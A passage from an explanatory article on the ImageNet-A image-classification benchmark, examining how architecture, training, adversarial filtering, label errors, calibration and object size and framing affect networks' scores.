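| DeiT-base | 81.8% | 27.9% |

Among networks with similar ordinary accuracy, DeiT now leads by 1.6 points in one case and 4.1 in the other. ResNet-101 is about twice the size of DeiT-small, so the transformer is still more accurate per parameter. But ResNet-101 scores 4.72% on ImageNet-A in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, so its accuracy has nearly quadrupled without any change to its architecture. Training also affects ordinary accuracy. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) raised ResNet-50 to 80.4% on ImageNet by improving only its training, slightly above the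 DeiT-small in the table.

Tang and colleagues instead gave 49 architectures the same light training, with 100 epochs and only mild augmentation. ViT-B/16, a transformer with essentially the same design as DeiT-base, scored 3.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 28.2% for DeiT-base in the original results. The team concluded that convolutional networks are more robust on natural images when training is equal. That seems too strong, because transformers depend heavily on augmentation and equal training isn't necessarily fair to them. With so little of it, ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet, about ten points less than ResNet-50. It still did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, by 3.9% to 2.1%, though the images had been chosen to fool ResNet-50.

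Tang and colleagues' results also make it harder to compare architecture with extra data, because the benefit of data differed between architectures. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 points and ViT-B/16's by 19, to 23.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested extra data only on a ResNet-50, and they might have concluded that data was the promising approach if they had used a transformer.

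A less obvious factor is the size of the input. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, borrowed ideas from transformers to redesign ResNet without self-attention. Their networks cut the picture into patches at the start, use larger filters and have fewer normalisation and activation layers. They beat DeiT-small on several other robustness tests, but not on ImageNet-A:

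| Network | Input of 224 by 224 pixels | Input of 320 by 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 15.5% |
| Redesigned ResNets (four versions) | 11.8% to 14.0% | 19.0% to 22.3% |
| DeiT-small | 19.9% | 23.6% |

The larger input more than doubles ResNet-50's accuracy and reduces DeiT-small's lead over the best redesigned network from 5.9 points to 1.3. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small. Input size also makes some high scores harder to interpret. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) reports 39.8% for a ResNet with some convolutional layers converted to self-attention, but that network also used 320-pixel inputs, so only part of its lead over DeiT-base can come from the conversion.

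The original conclusion about architecture was therefore partly right. Transformers do better than ResNets of similar ordinary accuracy when both are trained with a recipe that suits transformers, and no one has found a recipe that makes a ResNet-50 match DeiT-small at the same input size. But changing the training recipe alone has moved ResNet-101's score by about 13 points, and ViT-B/16 and DeiT-base score 24 points apart even though their designs are almost the same. Hendrycks and colleagues changed both the architecture and the recipe when they moved from ResNet to DeiT. Later networks have long since passed all these scores. HyperAI lists 50.6% for TransNeXt-Base, which trained only on ImageNet-1K and uses 224-pixel inputs, and the best models, trained on far more data, score above 90%.

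### Are the networks confidently wrong?

A wrong answer does less harm if the network gives it low confidence, because a person can then check it. The squirrel that ResNet-50 confidently labels a sea lion could be an extreme case, so Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct.

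The most common measure is the expected calibration error. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting a network's answers into bins by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_i) - \text{confidence}(B_i)\big|$$

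Here $|B_i|$ is the number of answers in bin $i$ and $n$ is the total number. Suppose a network gives 60 answers with 50% confidence, of which 5% are correct, and 40 answers with 90% confidence, of which 10% are correct. The gaps are 45 and 80 points, and the error is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 80 = 59%. Hendrycks and colleagues used the $\ell_2$ version, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, giving large gaps more weight. The $\ell_2$ error in this example is 61%.

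The paper's charts show $\ell_2$ calibration errors of roughly 30% to 65% on ImageNet-A. Low accuracy alone doesn't produce errors this large. A network that gave every answer 10% confidence and was right 2% of the time would have an error of only 8%. The networks were therefore confidently wrong, though their average confidence must have been well below the 99% in the squirrel example. Some of that confidence may come from discarding 800 of the 1,000 class scores.

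Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful if it is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues ranked the photographs by each network's confidence and plotted its accuracy on only the top 10%, 20% and so on, as if it had abstained on the rest. The area under this curve, which would be 100% if every answer were correct, was below 20% on ImageNet-A for the networks they charted. For example, a 101-layer ResNeXt gets 5.85% when it has to answer everything. Its accuracy rises when it answers only the photographs it is most confident about, but stays below about 25%.

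Newer networks are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy more closely. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models on ImageNet and several shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A, and found that the more accurate models also tend to be better calibrated on the shifted sets. This is partly because an overconfident network's calibration improves whenever its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same. But in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that confidence differed too. The older networks they tested (a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer) became extremely overconfident on ImageNet-A. Three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, had almost the same calibration error as on ordinary photographs, and ConvNeXt remained slightly underconfident. The newer networks also had more pre-training and newer training methods,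 so their architecture may not be the reason.

The usual fix for bad calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the toy classifier that gave "sea lion" 99.1% would give it 88%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose $T$ using ordinary photographs, which causes problems on ImageNet-A. The newer networks are underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the correction raises their confidence. Hekler and colleagues found that this can make them worse calibrated on shifted images than they would be without the correction.

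## How much of the collapse comes from the filtering?

The two networks used to filter ImageNet-A were bound to score close to zero on it, but the newly trained ResNet-50 was not used in the filtering and still scored only 2.17%. How surprising that is depends on how often two networks fail on the same pictures. Some overlap is inevitable, because some pictures, such as one of a dragonfly half hidden in reeds, are harder for every network, and the filter collects them.

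### A toy model of filtering

Suppose that 10% of photographs are hard and the rest are easy. A network fails on a hard photograph with probability 0.9 and on an easy one with probability 0.01. Among photographs of the same difficulty, the networks fail independently of one another. Each network is then right on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 90% of all photographs.

Now keep only the photographs that a first network misses. These are 9% of the collection from the hard group (0.1 × 0.9) and 0.9% from the easy group (0.9 × 0.01), so hard photographs make up about 91% of what is left. A second network, exactly as good as the first, gets 0.91 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.99 = 18% of them right. A stricter filter lowers its score further:

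| Photographs kept | Share of the collection | Share that are hard | Second network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Missed once | 9.9% | 91% | 18% |
| Missed twice | 8.1% | 99.9% | 10% |
| Missed ten times | 3.5% | almost 100% | 10% |

The second network is the same in every row, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 10% only because the mix of photographs changes. Most of the fall comes from the first miss. ImageNet-A's rule resembles the last row, because it kept a photograph only if the network misclassified all ten crops of it. But the crops overlap and go through the same network, so they amount to far fewer than ten independent attempts.

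At one extreme, every photograph would have the same 10% chance of being misclassified by any network. The first network's errors would then be due to chance, and the second would still score 90% on the photographs the first got wrong. At the other extreme, every network would fail on exactly the same 10% of photographs, and the second would score 0%.

The general rule uses the probability $q$ that a network fails on a particular photograph, which varies from one photograph to the next. After $k$ independent misses, the next network's accuracy on the remaining photographs is

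$$1-\frac{E[q^{\,k+1}]}{E[q^{\,k}]}$$

where $E$ is the average over the whole collection before filtering. With a single miss, the next network's failure rate works out as $E[q] + \mathrm{Var}(q)/E[q]$. The first term is its usual failure rate, and the second is what the filter adds, which grows with how much the photographs differ in difficulty.

In the toy model, a new network scores 2% on the photographs left after many misses if the chance that a network misses a hard photograph is 0.98 instead of 0.9. Ordinary accuracy stays at 90% if hard photographs make up about 9% of the collection. A network that is right nine times out of ten can therefore score 2% on the remaining photographs, but only if there is a group of photographs that nearly every such network gets wrong.

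Two ResNet-50 networks may share fewer than 98% of all their errors, because the filtering removed the errors that a retrained network would be most likely to avoid. It removed photographs that a network got wrong in one crop and right in another, and the 15% limit removed many near misses.

### From a filtered score to a failure rate

Someone who wants to know how often a network fails on photographs from iNaturalist can't read it off ImageNet-A. If a share $f$ of the downloads passes the filter, the network's accuracy on all of them is

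$$a = f\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-f)\,a_{\text{removed}}$$

ImageNet-A measures only $a_{\text{kept}}$, and only for the photographs the students picked. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report $f$ for most classes or $a_{\text{removed}}$ for any class.

Of the dragonfly downloads, 11% passed the basic filter. If a better network raised accuracy on those photographs from 2% to 90% and did no better or worse on the rest, the formula gives a rise of only about 10 points in accuracy on all the dragonfly downloads. This assumes that the 80 photographs in the final set are typical of the ones that passed, which is doubtful because repeated confusions were capped and the final photographs were selected by hand.

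### Which networks share the errors?

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested two sets of ResNet-50 weights from the software library torchvision. The older set scored 0.21% and the newer one 16.62%.

Random guessing would get 0.5%, and AlexNet, a much weaker network, got 1.75% in the same study. The older weights scored below both, which suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues filtered with those weights or similar ones. Similarly, ResNet-50 came last when Guo compared 103 classifiers on a sample of 600 ImageNet-A photographs.

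The newly trained network scored 2.17%, about two points above the older weights. That is roughly the gain from retraining the same design and getting different random errors. The newer torchvision weights, which were trained with different augmentation, scored another 14 points higher. The errors that ResNet-50 networks share therefore depend on their training as well as their design.

Networks weaker than the filter models also fail, as AlexNet's score shows, though filtering doesn't guarantee this. Hendrycks and colleagues point to PIQA, a set of questions about physical common sense, where BERT's errors didn't reliably transfer to GPT-1, a weaker language model, apparently because some of the difficulty was specific to BERT. Weaker models fail on a filtered set if the difficulty comes mostly from the items themselves, so that what is hard for a good model is even harder for a poor one.

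### The knee at ResNet-50

Taori and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. On unfiltered test sets such as ImageNetV2, the points lie close to a straight line. On ImageNet-A, they form what the team calls a "knee". Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs all score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

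Selection alone could produce a curve like this. Suppose the same photographs are harder for every network, so that a better network gets everything right that a worse one does, and some more. If ResNet-50 is right on 92% of ordinary photographs, a filter that removes those keeps the other 8%, on which ResNet-50 and every weaker network score zero. A network with 93% ordinary accuracy gets one eighth of them right, or 12.5%, and one with 94% gets 25%. The slope is one divided by the share of photographs the filter keeps, so a stricter filter makes the curve steeper.

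ImageNet-A's photographs come from other websites, so this arithmetic can't predict the slope exactly. But it gives a figure of the right size without assuming that the better networks are especially robust. Taori and colleagues also conclude that the filtering causes most of the knee.

The position of the knee depends on the filter model. Guo applied ImageNet-A's rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs, using eight networks as the filter. AlexNet kept 861 of the 9,766 photographs (8.8%), ResNet-50 kept 2.3%, and BEiTv2-L, a far stronger network, kept 58 (0.6%). A set filtered with AlexNet would have been easier for almost every later network, and ResNet-50 might have scored well on it.

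Large gains on ImageNet-A are therefore weaker evidence of growing robustness than they appear. On ImageNetV2, the drop from ordinary accuracy is smaller but has been harder to reduce. One of the best models in the study, an EfficientNet-L2 also trained on Google's collection of 300 million images, narrowed it only from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Taori and colleagues compare the knee with the results on SWAG, a filtered set of multiple-choice questions. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. They take this as further evidence that filtering can create tests that are hard only for the kind of model that existed at the time.

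### Measuring robustness on a filtered set

The knee also complicates comparisons between networks, because a network can do better on a shifted test set just because it is more accurate overall. Suppose one network scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones, and a second scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

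Taori and colleagues separate the two effects with a measure they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of network $f$ on ordinary photographs, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on shifted ones, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard network with the same ordinary accuracy. If $\beta$ were 70% for the first network and 82% for the second, the first would have an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −6 points.

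To find $\beta$, the team converts each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fits a straight line to the converted accuracies of networks that had no special robustness training. This works very well for ImageNetV2.

Fitting a single line to networks' ImageNet-A accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy would be misleading, because the relationship bends near ResNet-50, the model used to filter the images. The line would run above the points near the bend and below those at the two ends. Networks about as accurate as ResNet-50 would then look fragile, while AlexNet and the most accurate networks would look robust, mostly because of the choice of filter model. Taori and colleagues therefore fit one line to the networks less accurate than ResNet-50 and another to those more accurate.

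"Natural Adversarial Examples" reports that training methods meant to make networks robust have little effect on ImageNet-A. It tested them on variants of ResNet-50, however, and the filtering holds down the score of every model with about that accuracy. A method could therefore make a ResNet-50 noticeably more robust to unusual photographs and still raise its score very little.

Fitting two lines also doesn't correct for how similar a network is to the filter model. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, the older ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both score 75.75% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, the transformer scores 9.64%, more than nine points above the ResNet-50. The newly trained ResNet-50's score suggests that about two of those points come from testing the older weights on photographs chosen because they misclassified them. The rest could reflect a real advantage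 of the transformer, or just that it resembles the filter models less.

### Filtering with CLIP instead

A dataset filtered with a different kind of model helps to separate these possibilities. Taesiri and colleagues filtered ImageNet-Hard with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions from the internet. CLIP does zero-shot classification, matching a picture to written class names without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Their version, ViT-L/14, processes pictures with a transformer.

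CLIP classified 324 crops of each picture, taken at different zoom levels and positions, and the picture was kept only if CLIP got every crop wrong. The candidates came from ImageNet's validation set and several test sets derived from it, including ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, a set of sketches and ObjectNet, which contains everyday objects photographed in unusual poses and surroundings. ImageNet pictures with artificial snow, fog and other corruptions were also added.

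CLIP failed on 13,925 pictures. The researchers removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as a completely black picture labelled "great white shark". One researcher then flagged 3,133 pictures with doubtful labels, and after 41 students reviewed them, the team dropped 2,280. Finally, they removed 370 from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "tub" and "bathtub", which left 10,980.

The table compares six networks from the study on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on the two filtered sets:

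| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A (filter: ResNet-50) | ImageNet-Hard (filter: CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 1.75% | 7.34% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45% | 1.37% | 10.86% |
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 2.69% | 12.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 0.21% | 14.74% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 9.64% | 18.52% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 71.28% | 1.86% |

CLIP and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but each comes last on the set it was used to filter. CLIP beats ResNet-50 by 71 points on ImageNet-A and loses to it by 13 on ImageNet-Hard. AlexNet, a design from 2012, also beats CLIP on ImageNet-Hard, but this is not good evidence that AlexNet recognises objects better. ResNet-50's last place on ImageNet-A is just as unreliable as a measure of its ability.

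The other networks keep nearly the same order in both filtered columns. ViT-B/32 beats ResNet-50 by almost four points on ImageNet-Hard, even though the filter there was a transformer, CLIP. Its lead on ImageNet-A is therefore probably not just a result of filtering with a ResNet. However, CLIP was trained so differently that the two transformers may not have much in common.

CLIP's errors transfer strongly to similar models. A version of CLIP with larger inputs scores 2.02%. OpenCLIP is a family of open models of the same type, and all 68 tested score below 16%. ResNet-50 scores higher than all but two of these 68. The OpenCLIP models with the same ViT-L/14 design as CLIP score between about 9% and 16%, depending on their training data, so here too a change in training avoids some of the errors.

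The highest score in the original study was 39.00%, from EfficientNet-L2, which gets 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet. It used extra training data and inputs of 800 by 800 pixels, compared with 224 by 224 for the networks in the table, so its lead has several possible causes.

### Why the two sets aren't mirror images

CLIP gets 71% right on the set filtered with ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 gets only 15% right on the set filtered with CLIP. These scores would have to be nearly equal if both sets came from the same collection of photographs and a single miss were enough to pass either filter. Two networks with equal accuracy make the same number of errors, so the photographs that both get wrong are the same share of each network's errors, and each network would get the same share of the other's errors right.

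Several differences between the sets could contribute to this. Failing on 324 crops is a much stricter condition than failing on ten. ImageNet-Hard also has 1,000 classes instead of 200, so confusing two similar dog breeds counts as an error again. The kinds of pictures differ too. In a random sample of 600 from ImageNet-Hard, Guo found 323 from ImageNet, 180 sketches, 77 from ObjectNet and only 6 from ImageNet-A.

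Wrong labels are probably more important, because a strict filter keeps mislabelled pictures along with hard ones. Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard's labels were still wrong after their review. Guo checked the half of the dataset that comes from ImageNet against a later relabelling and found that 32% of those pictures have no correct label among the accepted answers. Combining this with one volunteer's judgements on a sample of the other half gives about 36% for the whole set.

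This may explain why scores soon rose steeply on SWAG and ImageNet-A but not on ImageNet-Hard. In November 2026, the best of Guo's 103 classifiers scored only 42.2% with the original labels. Accepting corrected labels as well raised this to 55.5%.

The corrections also affect which models appear robust. On ImageNet-Hard, they raise the average effective robustness of zero-shot models such as CLIP from −3.7 points to +2.1. On the ImageNet half, where people made all the corrections, the average rises from −12.5 to −8.4. Two AI models made the corrections for the other half, so the overall change from negative to positive is less certain.

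### What selection can't explain

The asymmetry could also arise because CLIP is better than ResNet-50 at recognising objects in unusual photographs. ObjectNet is a fairer test because nobody chose its photographs by checking which ones a network got wrong. CLIP scores 66.32% on it and ResNet-50 scores 36.18%. CLIP's advantage outside ordinary ImageNet photographs is therefore real, but the 30-point gap is much smaller than the 71-point gap on ImageNet-A.

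ResNet-50 also has trouble with unusual photographs that haven't been filtered, and its accuracy on ObjectNet is about 40 points lower than on ImageNet. The two tests cover different classes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and some of ObjectNet's labels may be doubtful. Taori and colleagues mention a reanalysis that accounted for the label problems and still found a substantial drop.

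The filtering exaggerates a weakness that already existed. It accounts for the filter models' scores and probably for most of the knee, and it widens the gap between ResNet-50 and later models. But filtering can't make independently trained networks fail on the same photographs unless those photographs already share something that causes the errors. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report ResNet-50's accuracy on a random sample of their downloads with checked labels, so we don't know how much of the fall from 90% to 2% comes from the filter and how much from the new sources.

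The fact that many networks get the same photograph wrong also doesn't show why they do. Guo found 1,892 ordinary ImageNet validation photographs that all 66 networks in one group got wrong. If each network had missed a random quarter of the photographs, there would almost certainly be none that all 66 missed. But 61% of the 1,892 had wrong labels, so most of the agreement came from errors in the dataset. The students' review should have made wrong labels much rarer in ImageNet-A, but a newly trained ResNet-50 would score close to zero whether the photographs had passed the filter because of tiny objects, misleading backgrounds or labels that the students failed to correct.

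## Do small objects and cluttered framing cause the errors?

ResNet-50 might miss a distant dragonfly in a wide shot but recognise the same dragonfly close up. Researchers can check this without retraining the network by giving it a different crop of the same photograph. Enlarging the middle of each ImageNet-A picture raises ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to about 15%, and cropping to the labelled object by hand raises it to 25%.

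### Why size could matter

ResNet-50's last convolutional layer represents a 224-by-224-pixel image as a 7-by-7 grid of cells, each with its own list of features. The network averages the features over all 49 cells and computes the class scores from the result, so an object that fills only a couple of cells has little weight.

Suppose a squirrel fills two cells, and each adds 20 to the total for "fox squirrel". The other 47 cells show wet rock, and each adds 1 to "sea lion". Averaged over all 49 cells, "sea lion" scores higher, 0.96 to 0.82. If the squirrel is twice as wide and twice as tall, it fills eight cells, and "fox squirrel" scores higher, 3.27 to 0.84. Real cells overlap in what they respond to, but the arithmetic is similar.

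Small objects are also rare in training. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that the boxes annotators had drawn around ImageNet's objects cover about half the picture on average, usually near the centre. Training normally enlarges objects further by stretching random crops to the full input size. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks with increasingly tight random crops. As the crops got tighter, the networks did better on partly visible objects but worse on small ones.

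### Enlarging the centre

The usual centre crop resizes a picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the middle 224 by 224 pixels. Taesiri and colleagues tried other lengths for the shorter side. At 448 pixels, for example, everything in the crop is 1.75 times as wide as usual, and the crop cuts off more of the surroundings.

Enlarging and centre-cropping in this way raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%, or almost 1,100 more photographs classified correctly. Res2Net-50 scored about the same with the usual crop. (The paper's main results table gives ResNet-50's starting accuracy as 0.21%, a difference of nine photographs.)

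Some of this gain might come from undoing the filter, since any new crop gives ResNet-50 another chance at a photograph. Taesiri and colleagues' other tests help to rule this out as the main explanation. They gave each network many crops of a photograph, took the highest confidence that each class reached in any crop, and chose the class with the highest value. This needs no knowledge of the label. They tried it with different kinds of crops:

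| Crops | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual centre crop only | 0.21% | 9.64% | 71.28% |
| Standard ten crops | 2.43% | 12.32% | 78.25% |
| Nine positions, shorter side 224 pixels | 3.04% | 8.12% | 71.69% |
| Many positions, picture shrunk | 2.79% | 7.79% | 60.71% |
| Many positions, picture enlarged | 16.11% | 24.69% | 76.57% |

ResNet-50 reaches only 2% or 3% with new crops that aren't enlarged, about what a newly trained ResNet-50 scores. Enlargement accounts for the rest of the gain, and it also helps networks that weren't used in the filtering, such as ViT-B/32. Taesiri and colleagues attribute ViT-B/32's 24.69% to zooming to the centre, but that score combines more than a hundred enlarged crops from different parts of the picture, so it isn't comparable with ResNet-50's 14.58%.

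The same enlargement lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, by 2.5 points for ResNet-50 and 1.4 for ViT-B/32. Many objects in those photographs already fill the frame, so a tighter crop cuts parts of them off.

CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, by contrast, falls whether the centre is enlarged or shrunk, and it gains more from the standard ten crops than from the enlarged ones. Taesiri and colleagues suspect that CLIP already does something like zooming internally. They add that it may need some background to recognise an object. In either case, small objects don't seem to be a serious obstacle for CLIP.

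Enlarged crops helped much less when the network didn't use them for its final answer. MEMO adjusts a network's weights for each test photograph so that the network gives more consistent and confident answers on 16 altered copies. The network then classifies the photograph in its usual form. When the copies were random enlarged crops, ResNet-50 reached only 1.31% accuracy.

### The best of 324 crops

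Taesiri and colleagues' best-known figures are much higher. They resized each photograph to 36 different scales, with a shorter side of between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and took a crop at each of nine positions in a three-by-three grid. This gave 324 crops per photograph. They then counted a photograph as correct if the network got at least one crop right:

| Network | Usual crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
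|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 31.37% | 42.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64% | 68.43% | 78.03% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 97.16% | 98.45% |
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 18% | 100% |

These are upper bounds, because picking the right crop requires knowing the label. If ResNet-50 classifies 323 crops of a squirrel photograph as "sea lion" and one as "fox squirrel", the photograph counts as correct, but a user without the label would have no reason to prefer that one answer. The best-of-36 column also uses the labels to choose the 36 crops. Taesiri and colleagues first chose the crop with which the most photographs were classified correctly, then the one that worked for the most of the remaining photographs, and so on until they had 36.

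The random baseline assumes a guesser who names a different class each time. With 200 classes, 36 guesses include the right one 18% of the time, and 200 or more always do, so the baseline for 324 tries is 100%. If the guesser could repeat classes, the baselines would be about 16.5% for 36 tries and 80% for 324. ResNet-50's 66.68% is below both 324-try figures because its crops overlap and it often predicts the same few classes, so the the result doesn't show that it is worse than guessing. Its best-of-36 score is well above the baseline, which suggests that it recognises many of the objects in at least one view.

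Guo found a more direct sign of how generous this scoring is by running the 324 crops on ordinary ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. At least one crop produced the original label for 90% of the correctly labelled photographs and for 78% of the mislabelled ones, which don't show the labelled object.

The fixed centre zoom produces a smaller gain but is better evidence, because the network gets one view of each photograph and gives one answer. If Taesiri and colleagues chose the scale by its score on ImageNet-A, they also relied on some hindsight, but they had to use the same scale for all 7,500 photographs.

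### Centre bias

The centre was also the most useful place to crop. When Taesiri and colleagues limited the crops to one of the nine positions at a time and again counted the best crop, ResNet-50 scored about 25 points higher on ImageNet-A at the centre than at the worst position. The gap was about 23 points on ObjectNet, but only 1 to 5 points on ImageNet and the other sets they tested. They call this a centre bias.

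Fatima and colleagues found that ImageNet's objects are also usually near the centre, so it is odd that ImageNet's gap is so small. Object size probably explains this, and ImageNet-A's objects may be smaller than ImageNet's but no more central. A dog that fills half the picture extends into most of the nine crops, while a small dragonfly in the middle is lost as soon as the crop moves.

Taesiri and colleagues warn that a new network could do better on ImageNet-A by learning to focus on the centre of the image, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. Their warning doesn't show that any particular network improved this way. But a tighter crop or a larger input can account for a few points' difference between published scores.

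### Finding the object first

Zooming to the centre fails when the object is somewhere else. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and Huawei, tests networks that are given help finding the object. The researchers concluded that ImageNet-A's backgrounds are larger, more cluttered and more unusual than ImageNet's. Taesiri and colleagues later supported the claim about clutter, using a program that can detect 1,203 kinds of object. It found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

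The Tsinghua team also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to an answer, on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. In about 70% of the photographs that a ResNeXt-50 got wrong, the team judged by eye that the area highlighted for the wrong answer didn't overlap the labelled object. This is consistent with the background causing the errors, but the same pattern would appear if the network had classified another object in the scene.

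For the main experiment they turned classifiers into object detectors. Faster R-CNN, the detector they used, proposes rectangles that may contain an object and classifies each one. The team took the class of the most confident rectangle as the answer for the whole photograph. In a separate test, ten volunteers who knew the labels drew a rectangle around each object, and the unchanged classifiers saw only what was inside:

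| Network | Usual input | 800 by 600 input | With detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 3.91% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 7.43% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 15.32% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | not tested | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | not tested | 53.95% | 59.63% |

AdvProp is a training method that uses adversarial examples as additional training pictures. EfficientNet-B7's usual input here is 600 by 600 pixels.

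The detectors' gains might come partly from their training. The Tsinghua team had 110,664 ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, with boxes around the objects, and trained the detectors on four fifths of them for 11 additional epochs. The boxes were new information, and the additional training covered only the relevant classes. The classifiers in the 800 by 600 column had ten additional epochs, but without boxes. A fairer control would have trained a classifier on the same photographs and ignored the boxes. Without that control, ResNeXt-101's gain of almost 15 points over the larger input can't be credited entirely to finding the object.

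EfficientNet-B7 avoids most of this problem because the team lacked the resources to retrain it as a detector. A ResNeXt-101 detector picked the 20 most promising rectangles, and EfficientNet-B7 classified them with its original weights. It gained 7.7 points, or 9.3 with AdvProp. The detector's training boxes still influenced which rectangles EfficientNet-B7 saw, but the experiment was meant to provide that help.

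Cropping by hand needs no retraining, and the network classifies each photograph only once. Unlike any automatic method, the volunteers knew what to look for, so the last column shows roughly what near-perfect framing could achieve. They also removed 127 photographs that contained objects from several classes or that they couldn't recognise even with the label, but this can explain at most a point or two of the gains.

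### Size or surroundings?

Cropping by hand removes the surroundings and also enlarges the object, because the network's input size stays the same. To separate these effects, the Tsinghua team fed the cropped objects to ResNet-50 at about their original size in pixels, using smaller inputs. The network scored 16.94%, compared with 25.17% when the crops were enlarged to 224 pixels. The team concluded that about 17 points came from removing the background and about 8 from enlargement.

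We can't conclude from the 17-point gain that the backgrounds were misleading, because removing a blank wall would also help. The object would then fill more of the grid that the network averages over. Enlarging the whole picture leaves the object's share of the grid unchanged, which may be why the 800 by 600 input helped so little.

The results also differ by object size. In the last column, the cropped object has twice as many pixels in each direction:

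| Object's longest side, as a share of the frame | Photographs | Cropped at original size | Cropped at double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| Up to 1/16 | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |

In about 41% of the photographs, the object's longest side is no more than a quarter of the frame. In another 29%, the object spans more than half the frame, and ResNet-50 gets few of these right even after cropping and enlargement. This is probably because a small dragonfly can pass the filter on size alone, while a large one has to be difficult in some other way that a better crop doesn't fix. When Guo replayed the filter on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the objects in those that passed also tended to be small, covering about half the usual area.

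Fatima and colleagues avoided the filter by making small objects out of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They cut out the rectangle around each object and used an image-editing model to fill the hole. Then they pasted the object back at one of three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from another class. A ResNet-50 that scores 76.13% on the unaltered photographs did much worse on the new ones:

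| Share of picture covered | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% | 46.57% |
| 9/64 | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% | 27.37% |
| 1/16 | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% | 7.03% |

An object's size affects accuracy much more than its position. Shrinking a centred object from a quarter of the picture to a sixteenth lowers accuracy by 27 points on its own background and 38 on another, while moving it to the corner never lowers accuracy by more than about 6. Switching to an unfamiliar background also does more harm when the object is small, lowering accuracy by 30 points for the smallest centred objects and 19 for the largest. Presumably the network relies more on the surroundings when the object covers few pixels.

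Small objects can still be recognisable. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of all these combinations, it correctly classified 54.56% of the smallest centred objects on foreign backgrounds. So 56 by 56 pixels contain enough information to identify many of these objects, and the original network's failure must be partly due to its training. However, a pasted rectangle has visible edges, and the fine-tuned network may have learned to look for that outline, which a real dragonfly in a field doesn't have.

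### The errors that remain after good framing

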